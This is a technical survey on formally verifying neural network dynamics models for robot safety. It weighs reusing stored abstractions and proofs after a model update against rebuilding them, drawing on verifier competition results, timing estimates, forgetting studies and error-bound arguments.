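Reusing old results is awkward when cell borders move, because each reachable set, margin and split tree belongs to a particular cell. An engineer who wants to keep these results must also keep most of the old partition, which may suit the network less well after each update.

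Reusing stored data can also preserve an old mistake. Suppose a bug in the first build gave B a reachable set of 1.1 to 1.8 when the true set was 1.1 to 1.9. The update to 0.88 raises the output in B by between 0.08 and 0.16. Adding this to the stored set gives 1.18 to 1.96, so B still seems to lead only to itself, and the repaired graph lacks a real transition. A rebuild might introduce new errors, but it wouldn't carry over the error in the stored set.

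Reuse also requires extra code to match files with network versions, compare weights and decide what is still valid. It can be slower than a fresh run, as it was for IVAN after large random changes and for templates when few queries matched.

### How fast verifiers were in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organizers run every verifier on equally priced cloud machines. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Ten of the 13 tools ran on machines with GPUs in 2026, compared with four of seven the year before.

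GPUs help because the leading method no longer solves a separate optimization problem for each case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that older verifiers solved a linear program at every leaf of the split tree, while β-CROWN, the method inside α,β-CROWN, uses multipliers instead. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on an output y in the case where a unit's input z is at least zero. For any β ≥ 0,

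y ≥ y − βz whenever z ≥ 0

so a lower bound on y − βz over the whole cell is also a lower bound on y in this case. If y equals z and z lies between −1 and 1, ignoring the split gives a lower bound of −1. With β = 1, y − βz is zero everywhere, and the bound rises to 0. The verifier adjusts β by gradient descent. Each step consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases together.

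The ACAS Xu controllers are a useful guide to individual running times because they have 300 ReLU units, and the neural dynamics models in Adams and colleagues' timings had between 60 and 500. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first attempts to verify these controllers took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

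α,β-CROWN took about 6.3 to 8.7 seconds per query, but 6.0 seconds of that was start-up time. The next table subtracts each tool's start-up time and compares an easy query with two of nnenum's slowest. The property held in all three.

| Tool | Hardware | Easy query | Slow query 1 | Slow query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1.4 s | 2.4 s | 2.3 s |
| CORA | GPU | 2.0 s | 6.6 s | 6.4 s |
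| NeuralSAT | GPU | 12.4 s | 13.6 s | 15.6 s |
| PyRAT | CPU | 0.3 s | 52.4 s | 51.1 s |
| nnenum | CPU | 0.2 s | 61.4 s | 60.6 s |

On the easy query, nnenum was the fastest of the five verifiers, but α,β-CROWN was about 26 times as fast as nnenum on the slow ones. So a query that takes up most of one verifier's total time may be quick for another.

Two other benchmarks in the 2025 competition are closer to a dynamics model. One, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the system dynamics, the controller and a neural safety certificate into a single network, and each query covers the whole bounded state space. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. NeuralSAT completed four of the proofs and PyRAT two. α,β-CROWN's proofs typically took 1 to 2.5 seconds, excluding start-up.

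The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, contains an actual neural dynamics model, a small ReLU network trained to imitate a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. The task is to prove that a neural controller stabilizes this model. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries, and no other tool has a result. But the α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, so this is weak evidence about how the tools compare.

Verifiers are still improving. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported that Clip-and-Verify more than halved both the problem size and the running time of verifying stability certificates. The technique discards parts of a case that can't contain a violation and tightens the inner-layer bounds on the rest.

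Other researchers have improved the order in which branch and bound visits its cases. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising branches but still tries others. Their method was up to 15.2 times as fast as existing verifiers on digit classifiers and up to 24.7 times as fast on photograph classifiers. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* describes a search that explores widely at first and gradually concentrates on the most suspicious cases. It reports speedups of up to 25x on digit classifiers and 80x on photograph classifiers.

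As with Olive, a better order helps mainly when a counterexample exists. These methods can therefore quickly confirm that a doubtful transition in an abstraction is real, but they save little time in ruling out a spurious one.

### The baselines behind the published speedups

The speedup from reuse depends on the speed of the fresh run used as the baseline. Most of the studies compared their method with the same verifier without reuse, or with a closely related verifier.

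| Method | Baseline for a fresh run |
|---|---|
| IVAN, image classifiers | A verifier based on linear programming |
| IVAN, ACAS Xu | RefineZono |
| DeepInc | Marabou |
| Olive | Plain branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN on a CPU |
| FANC | The same verifier without templates |
| Wei and Liu | The same verifier without old branches or interval weights |

This is a fair way to measure what reuse adds to a given verifier. But an engineer choosing between reuse and a rebuild needs to compare reuse with the fastest fresh run available. No published study appears to have compared a method that reuses splits or templates with a leading verifier on a GPU. Olive's comparison comes closest, but it didn't use a GPU. Teuber and colleagues also compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, but they bounded the difference between two networks, which is a different task.

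The ACAS Xu times suggest that reuse would give a smaller speedup on a GPU. α,β-CROWN needed 1.4 seconds for an easy query and about 2.4 for a hard one, so much of the time may go into steps that every query requires. If reuse can't shorten those 1.4 seconds, removing all the other work would make the hard query only 1.7 times as fast. IVAN's average speedup on these controllers was 3.8x, measured against a slower verifier. A reuse method designed for GPUs might also shorten the steps that every query requires, but nobody seems to have measured this.

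### How long a rebuild would take

On a single machine, a simple estimate of the time for a rebuild is

cells × control inputs × time per query

One query can check all sides of a successor set, so each pair of cell and input needs only one query. The table below uses the ACAS Xu times for α,β-CROWN, with 7.5 seconds as the typical time for a proof, including 6 seconds of start-up.

| How the verifier runs | 10,000 cells, 1 input | 10,000 cells, 10 inputs | 10 million cells, 1 input | 10 million cells, 10 inputs |
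|---|---|---|---|---|
| New start for every query | 21 hours | 9 days | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| One start, then 1.5 s per query | 4 hours | 42 hours | 174 days | 4.8 years |
| One quick pass in large batches | 0.25 s | 2.5 s | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Quick pass, then 1.5 s for each of the hardest 1% | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 42 hours | 17 days |

The first two rows are a poor model for organizing a rebuild because the competition runs its queries one at a time. Kaulen and colleagues list a batch mode among their ideas for future editions. A 10,000-cell grid could fit in a single batch of the size that Li and colleagues describe.

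The quick-pass row is calculated rather than measured. In a network with five layers of 100 units, CROWN traces the bounds at each layer back to the input, which takes about 25 million arithmetic operations per cell. The calculation uses an assumed GPU speed of a trillion operations per second, well below the peak speed of current hardware. Loading data and recording transitions would add some time.

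A quick pass alone gives a sound abstraction, but some cells will have spurious transitions that make the proof fail. The last row assumes that 1% of queries need a full verifier run to remove them. The true share could be much higher. In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, only 2,669 of the 10,000 cells were in the quick group. But an ACAS Xu query covers a much larger region than a typical cell, so 1.5 seconds may be an overestimate for most cells.

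On the small grid, reuse hardly matters. Even with ten inputs, the rebuild takes less than half an hour, probably less time than writing and testing the code for reuse would take. On the large grid with ten inputs, the rebuild takes 17 days on one GPU. If IVAN's 3.8x speedup carried over, reuse would cut that to between four and five days. But four GPUs would take about as long without reuse, and 100 GPUs would finish in a little over four hours.

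The number of hard queries therefore matters more than the number of cells. At 1.5 seconds each, one GPU can process 2,400 hard queries in an hour, or about 19,000 in an eight-hour night. That is 19% of all queries on the small grid with ten inputs, but only 0.2% on the large grid with one input. An engineer who updates the model nightly and has one GPU would start to benefit from reuse when the share of hard queries exceeds these levels.

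### False proofs and how to check them

A single false proof can leave a real transition out of the abstraction and invalidate the safety verdict. Rebuilding avoids errors in stored data, but it relies on the verifier for every cell.

Verifiers contain bugs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou verified every problem in one benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023, but this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The competition results did not expose the error because no other tool had found a counterexample in that benchmark.

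To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues built problems with known answers. They picked a random input within the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also trained it to classify other nearby inputs correctly, so that the usual search methods wouldn't find the planted counterexample. They then removed any problem in which a stronger search still found one. The finished benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

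The 2025 competition used 50 problems of this kind. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in each, while NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA 18. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these problems too, so it had an advantage in preparing for them.

Rounding makes some errors hard to classify. The verifier's mathematics usually assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so a counterexample close to the limit may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2025, the organizers counted 20 wrong or unsupported answers from CORA and 17 from NeuralSAT when they checked counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth. With no tolerance, the counts fell to 2 and 5. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none with or without the tolerance.

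For 2026, the organizers decided that a counterexample can prove another tool wrong only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle what counts as a violation so close to the limit. An engineer building an abstraction can avoid most such cases by enlarging every reachable set slightly. If the cells are 0.01 wide, adding 0.0001 on each side widens the sets by only 2% of a cell's width.

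Another simple check is to run the network on sampled states from each cell. If a next state falls outside the recorded successors, the abstraction is missing a transition. Sampling is more likely to find errors in a small cell with a few state variables than in an image classifier with thousands of inputs, but it can't show that no errors remain.

A stronger check is to have the verifier write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Marabou can already do this. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks. The proofs grow with the number of case splits, so they can take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to turn off some of its optimizations while producing them.

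Elboher and colleagues propose making proofs smaller by first merging units with similar ranges. The smaller network replaces the merged units with intervals wide enough to cover the values they could have contributed. One part of the proof shows that the smaller network covers everything the original can do, and the other shows that the smaller network satisfies the property. To save time, the verifier produces these proofs only after an ordinary run has succeeded. They present this as preliminary work and leave its evaluation for later.

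Checkable proofs are useful for both approaches. The checker works the same way whether the verifier found its case splits in a fresh run or took them from an old tree, so a bug in the reuse code can't get a false proof accepted. But the checker has to use the weights of the network that the engineer will deploy. If someone gave it the old weights by mistake, it would accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

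The two-part proof might even make reuse easier. If the smaller network also covers the retrained one, the second part still holds and only the first has to be proved again. Cheng and Yan's suggestion to store a simpler network relies on the same idea.

This checking is most practical on small grids. With 100 million queries, the engineer would probably have to check each proof as soon as the verifier produces it and then delete it, or check only a sample.

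### Hard cells and frequent updates

Those who favor reuse can reply that average times are misleading because a few hard queries often take most of the total. In the 2025 results for ACAS Xu, nnenum took between 32 and 62 seconds on each of three queries out of 186, and those three together made up more than half of its total time excluding start-up. Old split trees are most useful on such hard queries.

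This argument is weaker for α,β-CROWN, which settled the same three queries in under three seconds each after start-up. But a faster verifier only moves the point at which queries become hard. The braking study took 1,043 GPU-hours, almost all of it on the hard cells. Repeating that after every update would take 100 GPUs more than ten hours. A method that saved half the work on those cells would be worthwhile, although the system in that study includes a camera model and is much harder to verify than a typical dynamics model.

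The time for a rebuild can also change unexpectedly from one update to the next. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more undecided ReLU units. It draws on ACAS Xu and several sets of image classifiers, and includes some of the original networks alongside the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of its 220 problems within the time limit. The benchmark shows that two networks with identical predictions can differ greatly in how long they take to verify, although retraining, unlike Relusplitter, isn't designed to add undecided units.

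Frequent updates are a more serious problem for rebuilding. Wei and Liu's motion-prediction network changed at every time step, and verifying it from scratch took 11.55 seconds each time. Current hardware would shorten that, but a system that updates its model ten times a second has only a tenth of a second for each proof. An engineer can meet such a deadline by verifying ranges of weights in advance. If updates are less urgent, the engineer can keep using the old network until the rebuild is finished.

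An engineer can also combine the two approaches. A quick pass over the new network settles the easy cells without stored data, and the verifier uses old split trees only for the cells that remain. The verifier could also start from the old values of β at the leaves of those trees. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound for the new network as long as the verifier recomputes the bound itself, so a poor starting value would only slow it down.

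The 2026 competition also introduced a new version of its standard query format, which allows several networks in one query. An engineer could so use a general-purpose verifier to bound the difference between the old and new networks over a hard cell, but the bound would be tight only if the verifier tracked how the two networks vary together.

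## How far real updates move a dynamics model

Reusing an abstraction after an update saves time over rebuilding it only if most cells keep their transitions, which depends on how far the update moves the model's predictions. An engineer would need to know the largest change in the prediction within each cell, but nobody seems to have measured this for real updates. Researchers who update deployed dynamics models mostly report prediction errors, success rates and the number of weights they train. Some of these figures allow rough estimates of the change.

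### Small updates during operation

Robots that adapt while moving usually train very few numbers. Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, attached a payload to a quadrotor equal to 35% of its weight and updated its dynamics model in flight. The network has three hidden layers of 64 tanh units, trained beforehand on simulated flights. The update changes every weight matrix W by the rule

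new W = W + UΣPVᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the five strongest directions of the old matrix and stay fixed. Only the 5 by 5 matrix P changes, which leaves 100 trainable numbers in the whole network, or about 1% of its weights. The program ran three rounds of optimization on each recorded stretch of flight. Position errors fell by 21% on a figure-eight course and by 26% on a circle.

Altawaitan and Atanasov don't report how far the weights or predictions moved, but the expected change in the predictions follows from basic physics. Their simulated quadrotor has a mass of 1 kg, so it hovers with 9.8 newtons of thrust. With another 0.35 kg, the same thrust produces 2.5 m/s² less upward acceleration. Over one 0.01-second time step, the vertical velocity should therefore be 0.025 m/s lower than the old model predicted.

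On a grid with cells 0.1 m/s wide, that change is a quarter of a cell. By the earlier rough estimate for randomly placed faces, about a quarter of the cells need a new transition at hover thrust. With a time step of 0.1 s, the change is 0.25 m/s, or two and a half cells, and every cell needs a new transition. The quadrotor carries the payload in every state, so there is no unaffected region whose transitions could be kept.

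Other robots update only the end of the network. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) describes a ground robot whose model is a weighted sum of fixed neural networks. The robot updates only the coefficients of the sum, as often as the controller acts. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle model that adapts only its last layer's bias and the mix of several stored sets of last-layer weights, because adjusting all the parameters would be too slow for high-speed driving.

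Updates like these suit the margin test well. If the model is c₁g₁(x) + c₂g₂(x) + … and the functions gᵢ never change, then

D(q) = Σᵢ |c′ᵢ − cᵢ| · (largest value of |gᵢ(x)| in q)

The verifier can bound each gᵢ over each cell once. After that, testing a cell takes a few multiplications per update. The off-road model is harder to handle because it includes a recurrent network, whose memory would have to become part of the state.

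*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists further ways to adapt a dynamics model, such as taking gradient steps on its parameters, or detecting a change in the system and switching to another model. Switching is the easiest case if the engineer has all the models in advance, because each can have its own abstraction. The engineer then only has to check that the system is in a safe cell of the new abstraction when the switch happens.

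### Larger updates

A robot's operators may also retrain its model only occasionally. *NeuralActuator* (2026) describes a model of a robot's motors that needs recalibrating when the hardware or operating conditions change. Recalibrating it took 12 new trajectories, 70 passes over the data and 356 seconds. With updates this rare, an engineer would have plenty of time to rebuild a small abstraction.

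Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) retrained models much more often in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*. Their simulated robot arm has a state of 26 variables and learns six tasks in sequence, including opening a door and pressing a button. They compared their own method with ReLU networks that had four layers and 200 units per hidden layer. They retrained these networks every 250 time steps, each time until the error on held-out data stopped improving.

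The paper doesn't report how far the weights moved, but its training settings give a rough upper limit. The optimizer, Adam, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step, which was 0.0004. With 10,000 recorded transitions in batches of 256, one pass over the data takes about 40 steps, and each retraining runs for at least five passes, or about 200 steps. A weight that moved 0.0004 in the same direction at every step would travel 0.08 in 200 steps, and after seven steps it would leave a range of 0.0025, the width Wei and Liu proved for their motion network. Real weights move back and forth, so most would travel less, but it isn't clear how much less.

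Latent world models can change after every few actions. These models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next one. *AdaJEPA* (2026) recommends that such models keep training while in use, and reports that one gradient step per observed transition is enough to recover much of the planning performance lost when conditions change. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026) write in *LeMémoire* that AdaJEPA takes a step each time the robot replans and restores the original weights after each episode. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) reports that AdaJEPA's released settings allow up to 20 replans per episode, so the model could go through about 20 versions before each reset. The resets help with reuse because they keep the weights from drifting far, so one proved range around the original weights could serve every episode.

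Even these few steps can noticeably affect behavior. When Pinon and colleagues applied AdaJEPA's method to another latent world model, the model's success rate fell from 64.9% to 55.0% in a task that involved pushing an object, and rose from 71.4% to 87.4% in a task with a cube. Both results are for conditions within the training range.

### Forgetting

Training a network on new data can make it worse on old data, an effect called forgetting. Forgetting can invalidate an abstraction's transitions in cells far from the new data, even where the physical system has not changed.

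Forgetting was severe in the robot arm experiment. Each time the task changed, prediction errors on earlier tasks rose in the ordinary networks, except the one retrained on all the data so far. Average success over the six tasks was 25% with plain fine-tuning, 62% when the program kept a sample of 10,000 old transitions, and 73% when it kept all of them.

A model's predictions can change even when its error stays steady. If the old and new predictions are each within 0.05 of the truth, they can still differ by as much as 0.1, which may be more than a cell's margin. Keeping old data should reduce the number of cells that need new transitions, but the engineer still has to test each cell.

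Large video models show the same problem after training on very little new data. In *XEWorld*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video world model on 25 episodes of a robot that was not in its original training data. The image error fell by 30% for the new robot but rose by 69% for one of the original robots.

Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters also causes forgetting. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, 2026) trained a model that predicts both video and robot actions on sequences of ten simulated tasks. Success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 80 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 67 points with a low-rank adapter. The adapter also learned the new tasks less well, reaching 84% success compared with 94% for full fine-tuning. Replaying real data from earlier tasks removed almost all the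 forgetting, and replaying selected model-generated episodes reduced it to 2.3 points. After forgetting a task, the model could still generate plausible video of it, but its actions failed. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) treats forgetting as a problem for adapters on language models as well.

These results are image errors and success rates, so an engineer can't use them to work out how many transitions would fail. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that an update leaves predictions unchanged wherever there is no new data.

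Some methods are designed to discard old data. *Action Flow Matching for Continual Robot Learning* (2025) describes a buffer that drops old data as new data arrive, so that the model follows only the latest dynamics. This makes sense if the robot itself has changed, but if only one patch of floor has changed, the buffer drops the data that would keep the model accurate everywhere else.

### Why a low-rank or sparse change isn't local

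A low-rank update restricts how the weights change, not where in the state space the predictions change. Take a made-up network with two state variables, x and y, both between 0 and 4. Its first layer has the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and its outputs are

next x = 0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.1

next y = 0.8 ReLU(y) + 0.1

The grid has 16 cells, each measuring 1 by 1. An update now adds 0.05 to all four first-layer weights, two of which were zero. This is a rank-one change, since the added matrix is 0.05 times a column of ones times a row of ones. Both hidden units receive an extra 0.05(x + y), so both outputs rise by 0.04(x + y). The prediction changes in all 16 cells, by up to 0.32 in the far corner.

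A sparse change can also affect every cell. For example, raising only the weight that connects x to the first unit from 1 to 1.05 shifts the next x by 0.04x.

Most of the transitions survive the rank-one update, even though it changes every prediction. Ten of the 16 cells keep valid transitions, and the other six, all along the two lower edges of the grid, need new ones. For example, the cell with x between 0 and 1 and y between 1 and 2 used to send x to at most 0.9, and now sends it as far as 1.02.

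To make a local change, the engineer needs a unit that outputs zero in almost every cell. For example, adding the unit ReLU(x + y − 7) affects only the corner cell where both variables exceed 3, because x + y is at most 7 in every other cell.

Liu, Fu and colleagues use a similar idea in their model, which has a fixed, random first stage and a trainable last layer. The first stage converts the state and action into positions on 300 grids, each nine points by nine. On each grid, only the points nearest the position are active, about four of the 81. After every time step, the program recalculates only the last-layer weights attached to active points. The error on earlier tasks barely changed, and average success was 73%, the same as for the network retrained on all the data.

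Besides sparsity, the program's running sums also help keep it stable in this way. They summarize all past data, so each new solution takes the old tasks into account. The updates aren't strictly local, though. Two states at random positions would share an active point on about 35 of the 300 grids (12%), so learning about one would slightly change the prediction for the other.

### Do ReLU patterns survive fine-tuning?

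Old split trees work best if the same ReLU units remain undecided in each cell after an update. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for single inputs. For almost every input, a small enough change in the weights doesn't switch any unit on or off.

They also trained 18 combinations of network and dataset, most of them from scratch, and measured how many units switched on or off for fixed sample inputs after each batch. In most cases the switching died down earlier than the changes in the weights. They scaled each measure to its own range and averaged it over the run, and the mean ratio of weight change to switching was 3.85. But for the four small fully connected networks, which are the most like a dynamics model, the ratio was between 0.71 and 1.23, meaning the switching died down at about the same time as the weight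 changes.

Results for single inputs can also make old splits look more durable than they are. Suppose an update moves the second unit's threshold from 2 to 1.95 in the earlier four-cell network, f(x) = 0.8 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) + 0.3. Only states between 1.95 and 2 change their pattern, so about 99% of the state space keeps it. But the second unit, which used to be off throughout cell B, is now undecided there, so the verifier may need a new split in one of the four cells. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the change it allows shrinks to zero as an input approaches a threshold.

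Theory suggests that patterns survive when training barely moves the weights. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) reports that most patterns never change in this "lazy" regime, but a substantial share change outside it. Fine-tuning may fall outside this regime even though it starts from a trained network. In the simulations in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (2024), the linear approximation behind the lazy regime failed to reproduce low-rank fine-tuning and could not reach a small error.

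The closest measurement after actual fine-tuning comes from language models. *MoEfication* (2021) reports that fine-tuning only slightly changes the share of units that are on. This share doesn't measure how many units changed, since it stays the same if 20 units switch off and 20 others switch on. None of this work shows how many activation patterns survive the fine-tuning of a dynamics model.

### Adapting without changing the weights

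Some of the newest models avoid weight updates. In LeMémoire, a small network condenses the robot's stored past actions and their results into 16 numbers before every plan, and the world model takes these numbers as an extra input. When friction and other conditions went beyond the training range, the model succeeded at pushing an object 72% of the time, compared with 50% without the memory. ε-WM keeps its main networks fixed and adds two corrections based on recent prediction errors, one that fades within a few steps and one that lasts.

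Fixing the weights doesn't keep an abstraction valid, because the prediction for a given state still depends on the memory. The engineer could treat the 16 numbers in LeMémoire's memory as uncertain inputs, choose a range for each, and prove the transitions for every combination of values in those ranges. One proof would then cover all later adaptation that stays within the ranges. An interval network works similarly but has a range for every weight. But each successor set would have to cover every condition the model can represent, from a dry floor to a slippery one, and the extra transitions might make the safety proof fail.

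### Nobody has counted the surviving transitions

No published study appears to count how many cell transitions remain after a neural dynamics model is fine-tuned. Yang and colleagues define the transition table that such a study would compare before and after fine-tuning, but they compute it for a fixed network.

The closest test with real fine-tuning is Cheng and Yan's model car. It passed all four rechecks, but they covered a single output range instead of thousands of cells. DeepInc reports how many previously proved leaves still pass, but its weight changes were random, as were those in IVAN's test of larger updates. Wei and Liu's motion network is the most like a dynamics model, but its output limits were much looser than a cell's.

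### From small models to current world models

The models that engineers have abstracted are tiny compared with the world models that now learn in use.

| Model | What it works on | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues (abstracted) | 5 state variables | 500 hidden units |
| Altawaitan and Atanasov | Orientation, velocities and control input | 192 hidden units |
| Liu, Fu and colleagues, ordinary networks | 26 state variables | 4 layers, 200 units per hidden layer |
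| Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* | Color images, 64 by 64 pixels | 17 million parameters |
| *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* | Latent states from up to 3 frames | 19.9 million parameters |
| *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) | Video | 14 billion parameters |

A grid with ten cells per variable has 100,000 cells for five variables and 10²⁶ for the robot arm's 26 variables. A 64 by 64 color image contains 12,288 values, so even two cells per value would give about 10³⁶⁹⁹ cells. Fine-tuning the largest model in the table with a rank-256 adapter took about 10,000 steps and four days on eight H200 GPUs.

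The number of ReLU cases a verifier may face also grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the average number of patterns in an untrained network is at most roughly the number of units raised to the number of inputs. Its experiments suggest that this also holds during training. The limit is about 3,600 patterns for 60 units and two inputs, and about 3 × 10¹³ for 500 units and five inputs. A single small cell contains only a fraction of these patterns.

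Compressing the state before dividing it into cells, as Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian did, would help. But if retraining also changes the network that compresses the images, the same latent cell may represent different physical situations afterward, which can't happen with a partition of physical states. A cell marked unsafe could then stop covering the unsafe situations even if every stored transition still held.

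Nijjer found that latent states do move in this way. An agent learned one task, and its action-choosing network then stayed fixed while its world model trained on another task without old data. In three runs, the agent's score on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07, because the fixed network no longer received the latent states it had learned to use. When the agent kept all its old data, the world model still predicted the old task's rewards just as well, but the latent states drifted anyway. LeMémoire avoids this problem by freezing its image encoder.

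Claims that a finite abstraction keeps a continually updated world model safe therefore have little support beyond models with a few state variables. For models that work on images, researchers would have to build a sound abstraction of one fixed version before they could test how much of it stays valid after an update. In the meantime, an engineer could let the large model propose actions and use the abstraction of a small dynamics model to reject unsafe ones. Retraining the large model would not invalidate the small model's proof, but the robot would need reliable measurements of the small model's state variables.

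## Whether the guarantee about the real system must be renewed

All the tests so far compare a new network with an old one rather than with the real robot. A safety proof about the network applies to the robot only if the engineer also knows how far the network's predictions can be from the robot's actual behavior. Adams and colleagues, for example, state their guarantees for the neural dynamics model alone.

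### Adding the prediction error

Write F for the function that gives the real system's next state. An error bound ε for the network f guarantees that

|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every state x in the cells

Suppose the engineer enlarges each reachable set R(q) by ε on every side before recording the transitions. For any state x in q, the prediction f(x) lies in R(q) and the real next state F(x) is at most ε away, so

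F(q) ⊆ S(q)

The abstraction is then sound for the real system as well as for the network. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues describe the same step as adding a disturbance. The real next state is the network's prediction plus an unknown disturbance no larger than ε, so a proof that holds for every such disturbance also holds for the real system.

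Enlarging a reachable set by the error bound reduces its margin. In the four-cell network from earlier sections, f(x) = 0.8 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) + 0.3, the reachable set of cell B is 1.1 to 1.9. An error bound of 0.05 enlarges it to 1.05 to 1.95, so B still leads only to itself, but its margin falls from 0.1 to 0.05. An error bound of 0.2 enlarges the set to 0.9 to 2.1, which adds transitions from B to A and C.

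### Does the old abstraction expire?

One view is that every new network needs a new bound on its error relative to the real robot. A transition that passes the margin test is sound for the new network f′, but the test doesn't measure how closely f′ matches the robot's dynamics. Reusing transitions therefore saves only part of the work, and it may be the smaller part if renewing the error bound takes longer than recomputing the transitions.

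The engineer can get a bound for f′ without new evidence by adding the output change bound to the old error bound:

|F(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε + D(q)

If the weight rises from 0.8 to 0.84, the error bound in cell B rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. This sum cannot be smaller than the old bound, even if retraining improved the predictions. To prove that the new network is more accurate, the engineer has to compare it with the real system again.

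The opposing view is that the engineer may not need a new bound. The proof of the inclusion F(q) ⊆ S(q) used the old network, but the inclusion itself is about the real system, so it remains true after retraining as long as the real system stays the same.

*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) presents a controller based on this idea. The controller uses a fixed linear model with a known error bound to rule out unsafe inputs, and a second model, updated as data arrive, to choose the best of the remaining ones. A bad update can make the system perform poorly but can't make it unsafe. Aswani and colleagues also point out that the learned model's worst-case error is the old bound plus the largest correction the model can make, so using the learned model for the safety check would make the check stricter.

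### Intersecting old and new successor sets

If the real system hasn't changed, the engineer can use retraining to tighten the abstraction. Let S(q) be the old successor set and S′(q) the new one, and suppose both contain every real next state from q. Take any real next state y. It lies in S(q) and it lies in S′(q), so it lies in their intersection. Since this holds for every y,

F(q) ⊆ S(q) ∩ S′(q)

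For example, let cells B, C and D cover the states from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. From some cell q, the old network predicts next states between 2.1 and 2.6 with an error bound of 0.3. The real next state therefore lies between 1.8 and 2.9, and the old successors are {B, C}. The new network predicts 2.5 to 2.9 with an error bound of 0.2, which gives 2.3 to 3.1 and the successors {C, D}. Only C is in both sets, so the real system can move only to C. If D is unsafe, discarding the old abstraction would leave a spurious transition from q to an unsafe cell.

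Intersecting the old and new successor sets works only if the new set is enlarged to cover the new network's error. The new network's predictions all lie in C, so without this enlargement the new set is {C}. If the predictions are wrong by 0.7 for some state, the real system might move from there to 1.9, which is in B, and intersecting the old set {B, C} with {C} would delete a real transition. An engineer who has no error bound for the new network should keep the old successors unchanged.

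If the old and new successor sets have no cell in common, such as {B} and {D}, then at least one of the bounds is false or the system has changed. A single recorded move to a cell outside S(q) also refutes the old abstraction, provided that measurement error can't explain it.

Hashimoto and colleagues use repeated intersection as data arrive, as do Sağlam and colleagues, and this makes mistakes permanent. If Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the unknown function is smoother than it is, one false interval can remove a real transition, and later intersections cannot restore it.

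### When the old guarantee no longer holds

The argument for keeping the old abstraction fails if the real system has changed, which is often why engineers retrain. Once the quadrotor picked up a payload, its vertical velocity after one time step was about 0.025 m/s lower than the old model predicted. If the old error bound was 0.02 m/s and the old model had been exact at hover thrust, the bound is now false there. The argument is much stronger when the engineer retrains on more data from the same system.

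If the system changes slowly, the engineer may be able to keep part of the old guarantee. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) describes a controller that maintains a set of possible values for the system's unknown parameters. When the parameters can drift, the controller enlarges the old set by the largest possible change before reusing it. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) enlarges the set in a similar way for a servicing spacecraft, and also predicts how the set will grow over the planning horizon.

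The same correction works for cells. Suppose the real next state from q has moved by at most 0.15 since the engineer proved the old bound. The old set of 1.8 to 2.9 becomes 1.65 to 3.05, and its intersection with the new set is 2.3 to 3.05, which restores the transition to D. The enlargement must cover all the drift since the old proof, so old sets gradually become useless.

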